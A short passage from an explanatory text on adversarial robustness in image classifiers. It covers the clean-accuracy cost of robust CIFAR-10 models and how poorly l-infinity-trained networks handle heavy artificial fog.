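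Robust models also seem to lose more accuracy on untouched images than the geometry requires. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. But the pairing computations found no overlap between cats and dogs at five times the test radius, so they provide no evidence that an ideal robust classifier would have to lose this accuracy.

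A small perimeter in one norm also does not protect against other kinds of change. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog added, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so these images lie well outside the ball.
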